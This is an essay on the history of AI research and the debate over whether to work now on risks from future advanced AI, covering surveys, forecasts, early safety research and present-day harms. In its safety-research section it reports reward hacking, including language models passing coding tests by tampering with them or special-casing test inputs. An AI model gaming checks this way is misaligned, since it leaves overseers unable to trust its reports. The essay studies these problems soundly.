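Narrow systems were easy to compare because rival groups could run them on the same problems with known answers and count the mistakes. In speech recognition, the usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said.

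Suppose the speaker says eight words, "she bought a ripe pear at the market", and one program produces "she bought ripe bear at the super market". The program left out "a", replaced "pear" with "bear" and inserted "super", so its error rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. A rival program whose only mistake is "bear" has an error rate of 12.5%. A real evaluation uses far more speech, which the organisers keep out of the programs' training data.

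With such a score, a researcher can change one part of a program and quickly find out whether the change helped. A sponsor can check what last year's funding produced without relying on the researcher's description, which mattered after the inflated promises of the 1980s. Outsiders can also use a shared test to win an argument. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students entered AlexNet, a neural network, in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. Neural networks had been marginal in AI for decades, but AlexNet easily beat programs whose specialised algorithms had taken years to refine.

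Nobody had a comparable score for general intelligence. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, asked which tests help researchers make progress, and credited Turing's test of conversation with only some of the right qualities. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, wanted to build general AI, but they thought a comprehensive, detailed measure of it was practically impossible because human intelligence is so varied. Technical problems aside, they considered the lack of a common framework for comparing results the greatest obstacle to progress. A young researcher who chose general AI would therefore have had trouble showing progress. On the narrow tests, however, a group could repeatedly halve its error rate without making its program better at anything else.

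### The field's damaged reputation

People began to avoid the term "artificial intelligence", as Drew McDermott had feared. Companies went on selling rule-based programs as "business logic". Haigh writes that until recently, people were more likely to promote neural networks as "machine learning", "deep learning" or "big data" than as AI.

Haigh gives two reasons why neural-network researchers avoided calling their work AI. The AI winter had left a stigma, and the main AI organisations had favoured programs based on symbols and logic for so long that these researchers felt more comfortable elsewhere. When the chairman of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers in 2011, few were interested. IBM did not treat Jelinek's speech project as AI even in the 1970s, long before the winter. The use of a different label is therefore weak evidence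 that someone was ashamed of AI.

Nilsson offers more direct evidence that reputation affected what people worked on. The colleagues who feared for their respectability remembered critics attacking AI for its "flossiness". He thought their caution led to a retreat from "strong AI", by which he meant the attempt to mechanise human-level intelligence, towards "weak AI", which provides aids to human thought. He considered both worthwhile and thought strong AI was well worth the risk.

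Nilsson was reporting conversations, so we don't know how many researchers felt this way. The fear also predated the AI winter. When Nilsson interviewed for a job at SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him that neural networks were "premature" and that working on them could harm his reputation.

Nilsson also described a more cheerful motive. In *Routes to the Summit*, he compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. The climbers had developed such useful equipment, including many of the new probabilistic methods, that more and more of them left for "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defense. Counting the researchers in each field can't distinguish those who did narrow work because they found it worthwhile from those who were afraid of looking foolish.

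### Objections from inside the field

Some of the strongest complaints about narrow AI came from people who had built the field or worked in its leading laboratories. In 1991 Rodney Brooks wrote that nobody talked any more about reproducing the full range of human intelligence, and that he saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" instead. Pushpinder Singh, a young researcher working under Marvin Minsky, made a similar complaint in his 1996 paper "Why AI Failed". According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies*, he wanted to return to the integrated approach of the early years, and Bill Gates was among those who commented approvingly.

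Minsky was harsher. Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003) reports that he said in a speech that year that researchers had done almost nothing of interest in years. *Wired* quoted him as calling modern AI "brain dead". Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) adds that he was dismissing three decades of work, and autonomous robots in particular. His underlying objection, given in Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, was that researchers had "physics envy", the desire to reduce the brain to simple formulas, and were defining "smaller and smaller subspecialties". Minsky believed that a mind has many methods for coping with even one simple problem, which implies that perfecting a single method teaches researchers little about how a mind works.

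The researchers he criticized told reporters they felt a bit insulted, with good reason. Stuart Russell, whose 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig emphasized probability, thinks Pearl's work had a profound effect. He compares the work to George Boole's invention of a formal language for logic, and says leading researchers from rival camps adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years. If Russell is right, the field spent part of its supposedly brain-dead period learning how to reason under uncertainty, a skill that a general intelligence would also need.

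Brooks had turned to robots because he shared much of Minsky's complaint. Older robots such as Shakey built a model of their surroundings, made a plan within the model and then acted on it. Brooks pointed out that insects move fluidly and cooperate on complex tasks with tiny brains, and argued that robots should likewise achieve intelligent behaviour by interacting directly with the world. Both men thought the field had retreated. Brooks saw his robots as a way to reverse this, but Minsky considered them part of the retreat. By the early 2000s Brooks's company had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners, which were a narrow application even though his research had sought general principles.

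Minsky was also partly responsible for the field's limited choice of methods. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book on the weaknesses of simple neural networks, which helped drive such networks out of mainstream AI. These networks later turned out to be among the field's most adaptable techniques.

Mind Hacks defended the field on different grounds, arguing that people keep changing what counts as intelligence. In the 1960s sceptics said that computers would never beat people at chess because chess required intelligence, then decided that it didn't once computers began to win. This is a fair answer to the charge that researchers had achieved nothing, but not to the charge that they had abandoned general intelligence, because even an unbeatable chess program can only play chess.

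Nilsson made a more constructive proposal in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his description of the test. Engineers could in principle pass it by writing a separate program for every job, but Nilsson wanted a different approach. In a passage that Adams and colleagues reprint, he argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that start with limited built-in abilities and can learn any of thousands of jobs. An employer with a new kind of job would then teach the machine instead of commissioning another program.

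### The AGI minority

The researchers who took up the name "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s wanted much the same thing, but they also believed Goertzel's core hypothesis, that building systems of broad scope is a different kind of work from building narrow ones. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but its designers could not have applied its skill to another problem without extensive reprogramming. A faster Deep Blue would have played better chess but been no closer to reading a letter. Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel, made the same point about Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They wrote that people would have to reprogram much of its technology and score relevant data by hand to use it in a call centre.

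These two impressive systems did not generalise, but that does not show that mainstream methods never could. IBM's statistical techniques, for example, had already moved from one task to another. Whether general AI needed separate research is discussed at the end of this report, because the evidence came later.

At a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, the group tried to draw up a roadmap. Their first requirement was that a system take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, though it could change its own structure as it learned. They looked to child psychology for a route, since it describes how infants first learn to perceive and move, then to represent things in their minds, and eventually to reason about hypothetical events. They arranged seven test scenarios by the level of development each would demand. One test discussed in connection with the roadmap was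 to walk into a randomly chosen home and make coffee. But the group marked no specific routes from one scenario to the next, and they admitted that the field had nearly as many AGI designs as researchers. Builders who thought general AI was too vague to work on could have cited the roadmap as support.

The mainstream published these researchers' work but gave their goal little attention. The roadmap and Nilsson's 2005 article both appeared in *AI Magazine*, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) publishes. But when Doyle and colleagues listed ten areas of AI research in the 1990s, they included the construction of integrated, human-like systems only as one part of cognitive modelling. Shane Legg was still defending the subject in his 2008 thesis, where he hoped to promote the idea that intelligent machines could be "scientifically studied, even if just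 theoretically for now" (quoted by Baum).

### The AAAI panel on long-term futures

In 2008 the AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Public interest was growing, helped by Ray Kurzweil's writing about a "technological singularity", in which machine intelligence would transform the world. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, the panel was to address "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well-known presentists. None of the twelve people who wrote the AGI roadmap is on the list. The panel talked by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

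Co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. The members were equally sceptical about a singularity and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and redirecting attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

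That advice is close to Baum's definition of presentism, but the co-chairs gave no probability for an intelligence explosion and no argument against one. They came closest to an argument when they remarked that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. The members agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion better and judge how likely it was.

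The panel's members were also willing to prepare for some dangers that did not yet exist. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI maliciously, but the panel favoured research on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The members probably treated this danger differently because computer viruses already existed, and they could imagine a smarter virus and name the kinds of security research that might stop it.

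Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Its members had found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. One would expect this change if researchers had doubted advanced AI for technical reasons. But by then a prominent book and several celebrities had also made the subject more acceptable to discuss, so concern for their reputations may have kept some researchers quiet earlier.

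### The same division in nanotechnology

Baum noticed that researchers in nanotechnology, which engineers matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, had divided in a similar way. K. Eric Drexler popularised the term with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny machines that could copy themselves. According to MIT Technology Review, he foresaw an end to disease and poverty, but also new weapons of mass destruction.

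Selin (2007), in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology*, argued that speculative claims like these had helped give the new field legitimacy. People later shifted the meaning of "nanotechnology" towards present-day work so that the field could begin to deliver on its promises. According to Baum's summary of the study, a mainstream majority wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term nanotechnology at the expense of long-term work.

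The best-known clash was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who thought Drexler's molecular machines could not work. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied their debate in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* as an example of boundary work, the sociologists' term for efforts to settle what counts as science and who may speak for it. The outcome can affect funding and legislation. Kaplan and Radin found that people in the scientific press had also recruited the two men to help reduce a complex set of uncertainties to two opposing views. Accounts of AI as a contest between presentists and futurists may oversimplify in the same way.

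Selin's study suggests that researchers can benefit from grand expectations while a field is new, then distance themselves from those expectations when sponsors want results. It also gives another reason to doubt that presentism needed the funding collapse of an AI winter, because governments were increasing their spending on nanotechnology when mainstream researchers turned away from Drexler. One important difference is that chemists could dismiss Drexler as an outsider, whereas the people who made AI's boldest forecasts had run its leading laboratories.

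We also can't tell who was right from researchers' concern for their profession's reputation. Smalley's chemical objections to Drexler's machines were sound or unsound regardless of how they affected the reputation of chemists. The same applies to the objections of AI researchers who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

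## Can useful work be done now on AI that does not yet exist?

The builders' main argument against futurism is that people know too little about advanced AI to prepare for it. This argument from ignorance has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Work on a future problem is worth doing now only if people understand the problem well enough to make progress.
2. Nobody understands human-level or superintelligent AI that well.
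3. So work on the dangers of such AI is not worth doing now.

Three well-known presentists have defended the second premise on different grounds. Andrew Ng saw no path from existing software to dangerous machines. Oren Etzioni thought such machines were too far off to foresee. Rodney Brooks argued that people who predict them keep making the same mistakes.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 a reporter asked Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In the interview, which Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then kill some of them, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands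 of years away.

Ng had a technical reason for his doubt. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people did. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". If so, a safeguard designed for the programs of 2015 might not work on later ones.

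In 2016 he told a conference that he was happy for others to start committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one (Fortune, 2016). He did worry that AI might displace workers faster than industrialisation had. He could see how existing software might lead to job losses, but not how it might lead to a machine that turned on people.

Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Overpopulation builds up slowly, so settlers would see it coming and could limit arrivals. Futurists fear a problem that people may get only one chance to solve, which is more like a faulty airlock on the first ship. Engineers would want to fix it before launch, even if launch was decades away. But they could do so only if they knew roughly how the ship would work, and Ng doubted that anyone knew this about advanced AI.

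### Etzioni's survey of AI researchers

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions. Its single question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) answered.

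| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which is where 92.5% of the respondents had placed superintelligence. He published the result in September 2016 under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

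Etzioni was responding to Bostrom's use of a different survey. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Etzioni had some reason to want a different sample. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI and might be inclined to expect it early. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI.

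Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that the two surveys agreed, because a researcher who gives human-level AI an even chance by 2050 would naturally expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Russell had chosen that answer himself and was surprised to find it used as evidence that he saw no threat.

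Etzioni had not asked about threats, but Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of their respondents from the most-cited list gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. With only 29 people in that group, this evidence is also thin, but it does address whether experts see a threat.

Dafoe and Russell mainly objected that the case for concern never required superintelligence to be near. Bostrom had written that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book". They said Etzioni's reasoning would also imply that people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Two other futurists had explained the point in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin because they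 thought making such AI safe would take several decades.

Dafoe and Russell also told a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against confident claims that a technology is remote, although the AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s made the opposite mistake. It doesn't answer Ng's doubt about whether useful work can be done now, because nobody could have designed a safe nuclear reactor before Szilard thought of the reaction that makes one work.

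Etzioni replied that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk, and that "time will tell" on the remaining differences. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think Etzioni and Bostrom misidentified their disagreement, which was about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risks today. A survey of arrival dates measures neither. Prunkl and Whittlestone also read Ng's remark about Mars as a doubt about tractability.

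Dates still matter to many people in this debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mostly over forecasts and over what would cause what, and rarely over current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy described the technology's present state in compatible ways, but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% and LeCun put it at effectively zero.

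### Brooks and the mistakes of forecasters

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and what it would do to jobs, and listed seven mistakes that he thought led to it.

One mistake, according to Brooks, is to treat future technology as magic. He asked what Isaac Newton would make of a smartphone. Newton could not explain how it worked, so he would not know its limits. He might suppose that it could turn lead into gold, and fail to guess that it needs recharging. Brooks thought people were in the same position with superintelligence. It is so remote that they do not know its limits, so nobody can test claims about it.

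Another mistake comes from films, in which the world stays as it is now until a brilliant and hostile machine suddenly appears. Brooks expected less capable and less dangerous machines to come first, giving people time to adapt and change the designs. He also thought people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstration, and he has repeated this point since.

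These claims add a reason to think that waiting is safe, which Ng and Etzioni had not given. If advanced AI arrives in small steps and spreads slowly, people can study each version before the next one matters. But this reasoning fits robots better than software, because a company can give a new program to millions of people without manufacturing any hardware. Slow adoption would also not protect against a machine that did harm while still in the laboratory.

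Brooks sometimes claimed more about future AI than he could know. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes a passage in which his examples of "things that are not going to happen" include AI that has different values from ours and might try to destroy us. That is itself a prediction about machines in the distant future. Someone who doesn't know what such a machine could do can't rule out that it would be dangerous.

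Brooks has at least reviewed his predictions of 1 January 2018 every year. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judged that they had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. The dates below are the earliest he thought possible.

| Prediction from 2018 | Earliest date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The field agrees on a "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 | Large language models arrived on time |
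| A laboratory shows a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | 2023 | Only partly achieved, in his view |
| A laboratory shows a robot that carries a package from a van into a house | 2025 | No demonstration |
| A laboratory shows a robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 | No demonstration |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | 2030 | Open |
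| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands people as a six-year-old does | After 2050 | Open |

In mid-2026 Brooks also declared two predictions for 2028 correct ahead of time, because he saw no chance that robots would be making doorstep deliveries or physically caring for the elderly by then.

Brooks grades his own forecasts, and a forecast that something will not happen before a certain date comes true whenever progress is slow. His record is still impressive on robots, a field where he has spent much of his career and where many companies promised far more. It also counts against any sweeping claim that we know too little about future AI to do useful work on it now, because he made useful forecasts eight years ahead.

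Brooks's forecast about the next big thing in AI supports Ng's position more. Brooks correctly predicted that it would come no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key idea, but he admits he did not know it would be language models. A safety researcher who fully trusted his forecast in 2018 would have known when to expect a major change but not which kind of system to study.

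### When it makes sense to wait

Suppose that preparing for a dangerous kind of AI takes 15 years, and that the AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 20 years and a 70% chance of arriving in 50. Its median arrival date is then 50 years away.

A planner who looks only at the median will start work in year 35, which leaves exactly 15 years before the median date. If the AI arrives in year 20, nobody will have begun. The planner has accepted a 30% chance of being completely unprepared.

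If the AI could arrive as early as year 20 and preparation takes 15 years, nobody needs to start before year 5. People who wait until then lose nothing, and they can work on other problems in the meantime while they learn more about how the AI is likely to work. If preparation took only two years, they could wait until year 18. The latest safe starting date is the earliest arrival date worth worrying about, minus the time that preparation takes.

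So far the example assumes that early work will fit the machine when it comes. Suppose instead that work begun in year 5 has only a 20% chance of still applying in year 20. Let the harm from being unprepared be 1,000 units and the cost of the early work be 10 units. To keep things simple, assume that if the AI takes 50 years, people can prepare later either way. The expected benefit of starting early is then:

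0.3 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 60 units

The expected benefit of the work is six times its cost. But if the chance that the work still applies is only 1%, the expected benefit falls to 3 units and the money would do more good elsewhere. Funding the work and spending the money elsewhere do equal good when the chance is about 3.3%.

Etzioni's version of the argument holds only if the 30% is close to zero. A median beyond 25 years doesn't show that it is, since the median in the example is 50 years away and early arrival is still a serious possibility. For Ng's version to hold, the 20% must be close to zero, which can't be determined from a survey of dates.

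A futurist could answer Ng by assigning a larger value to the harm. If the harm is human extinction, perhaps it should count as a billion units, and then even a tiny chance that early work applies to future AI would justify doing that work. But this reasoning would support work on almost any disaster someone can imagine. Several such projects could compete for the same money, each with an invented probability and an enormous harm. Futurists therefore need evidence that early work has a real chance of applying.

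Waiting until year 5 is difficult because people have to recognize when it has come. Etzioni later suggested watching for warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. But AI may not gain abilities in the expected order. Someone who decided in 2018 to ignore advanced AI until a robot could cope with a cluttered house and a single step would still have been waiting in 2026, several years after language models had changed the field.

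### What researchers have forecast since 2016

Unlike Etzioni's survey, later ones collected probabilities, though they asked about human-level machines rather than superintelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those invited. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a similar survey from late 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the largest, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023.

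| Year of survey | Source | Even chance of human-level machines by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | 2061 |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2047 |

The date forecast in 2016 was 45 years away, so it fits the answers of Etzioni's fellows. The forecasts hardly changed over the next six years. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, researchers brought the date forward by 13 years, to only 24 years away. If 25 years is the foreseeable horizon, the new forecast put human-level AI within it.

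That change depends partly on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers how likely human-level machines were by given years, and the other half when the probability would reach given levels. The first group gave even odds of such machines within 34 years, and the second within 17. A separate group was asked about the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing as the automation of every task, and gave even odds by 2116. Forecasts that can shift by decades with the wording can't support a precise claim from either camp about when human-level machines will arrive.

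The early end of the forecast matters more for planning. In 2023 the researchers gave human-level machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. Etzioni's question could not have revealed such a belief, because a fellow who thought superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, but would probably take sixty, would have chosen "more than 25 years" and looked unconcerned.

Grace and colleagues also found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, though most still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Etzioni's headline would have described these researchers poorly, whatever the fellows believed in 2016.

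Grace and colleagues acknowledged that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. But the date these researchers forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, so doubts about their forecasts don't justify assuming there will be plenty of time.

### Which early safety work lasted

Whether early work can apply to later machines is partly a historical question by now. In 2016 six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems for future AI. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, agreed with the critics that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative and imprecise. They looked for problems that researchers could already study by experiment and that they expected to grow as AI became more capable and autonomous. They illustrated five with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

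- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every object, so it has to learn from a few answers that it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out new ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
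- **Distributional shift:** it learns habits in an office that are dangerous on a factory floor.

The clearest success came from work on oversight. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who had both co-written the paper, worked with Shane Legg and others to test a way to train a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used its predictions as the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip.

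OpenAI later used this technique to train the model behind ChatGPT, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. The researchers didn't need to know in 2017 that language models would become so important, because their method required only that people could judge which of two results was better. The technique also made language models more useful as products, so ordinary product developers might have invented it anyway. Even so, it is a strong counterexample to the claim that nobody can work productively on the safety of systems that don't exist yet.

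Reward hacking remained a problem in later systems. In the same line of research, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Language models that write software have since passed tests by tampering with them or by writing code that works only on the test cases. Amodei and colleagues had described the danger well but offered only preliminary ideas for preventing it.

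The early proposals for side effects have fared worse. One was to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. If the penalty depends on how much the room differs from its starting state, the robot will avoid breaking the vase, but it will also try to stop a person from moving a chair. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then have no reason to stop the person, but doing nothing can itself be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant change or as no change.

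Another proposal was to penalise the robot for having too much influence, using a mathematical measure of how many different outcomes it can choose between. By this measure, a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because it can only press the button or leave it alone.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out all these difficulties themselves. Penalties of this kind have not become a standard part of training language models. Developers rely more on human feedback and on restricting what a model can access. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing has also learned that people dislike broken vases, so its designer has less need to define harm from scratch. In 2016 few people were planning for a machine that would learn common sense this way.

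Exploration and distributional shift are less informative examples. Both are still problems, but machine-learning researchers had written a good deal about them by 2016, so their continued relevance owes little to concern about future AI.

The list's terms have remained in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) used them to organise a discussion of safety, while noting that a later survey of the field had added monitoring and effects on whole systems. Citations are weak evidence of usefulness, and a harder test is whether the list describes things that have gone wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real-world failures, but the categories missed important aspects of how people and institutions had used the systems. Amodei and colleagues had classified accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went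 wrong, a scheme that does not easily cover a hospital or police force using a working system badly.

### What ignorance rules out

The history partly supports Ng. Problems that researchers could describe in general terms and observe in simple systems remained when the systems became powerful, but detailed solutions were more likely to be superseded. The best early work also used experiments on existing programs, which a presentist builder could have approved of without caring about superintelligence.

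But Ng went too far in claiming that such work could not be productive. Etzioni's version fails because a distant median date can't show that waiting is safe. Brooks argues persuasively that robots spread slowly and that it is dangerous to plan for one vividly imagined machine. Neither point is a reason to leave a general problem unstudied once researchers can reproduce it on a small scale.

The presentist objection holds up only in a narrower form, as advice against building safeguards that depend on the details of a machine nobody can yet describe, especially if there is no way to test them. This advice helps in choosing which early work to do, but it doesn't settle how much of that work the world should fund.

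Even the early work that succeeded had to stay relevant for only a few years. ChatGPT appeared six years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and used the same general kind of neural network. Early work might not remain useful after fifty years or a switch to a completely new technique. Brooks's own forecasts favour the futurists on this point, because he expects many attempts to replace today's neural networks but no clear winner by 2036. If he is right, safety research on these networks is likely to stay relevant for about ten years.

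## Does concern about future AI draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument is that concern about future AI takes attention, money or political will away from the harms AI does now. Someone can accept that early safety research works and still make this argument, because they think people would do more good by dealing with the AI that already affects them.

### From Crawford to the "pause" letter

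Kate Crawford gave the argument its best-known early form in 2016, in an article that the New York Times published as *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She complained that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences, while engineers were building discrimination into the software that classifies people. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she suggested that this was because the loudest voices in the debate belonged to affluent white men, for whom a hostile superintelligence was perhaps the biggest threat. She wrote that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

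That October she and the legal scholar Ryan Calo turned the complaint into a proposal for research. Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in *Nature* that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, yet there was no agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people. One example was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care. Finding a mistake like this requires studying the hospital's routines as well as its software. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to fund much more such research. They thought hypothetical cases, such as a robot apocalypse or a driverless car choosing whom to kill,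 had dominated public debate.

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, warned that too much attention to an "AI apocalypse" might distract policymakers from immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects. He did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, but he accepted that even a remote chance of this might deserve some attention. His main objection was that the same time and money could do good elsewhere. He borrowed the phrase "AI Policy Winter" from the information scientist Solon Barocas, who feared one.

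The White House had already given similar advice for a different reason. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), officials wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They thought the government should adopt almost the same policies for now whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks already visible, and fund some research on longer-term capabilities. On this reasoning, concern about superintelligence is more redundant than harmful, because a politician who acts on the wrong worry will still adopt mostly the right policies.

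The argument became prominent again after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) objected to the letter, arguing that AI's harms "are real and present" and result from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It argued that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

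In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

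In their reply, they added to Crawford's complaint by arguing that someone who pictures AI as a powerful mind may blame the machine for a harm and overlook the company that chose to use it.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

Crawford's examples of present harm included COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American judges use its scores when making decisions about defendants. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the following two years, counting a new arrest as reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu et al., 2016) explained the method and reported that the program's predictions of reoffending were similarly accurate for black defendants (63%) and white defendants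 (59%). Its predictions of violent crime were right only 20% of the time.

But the types of error differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

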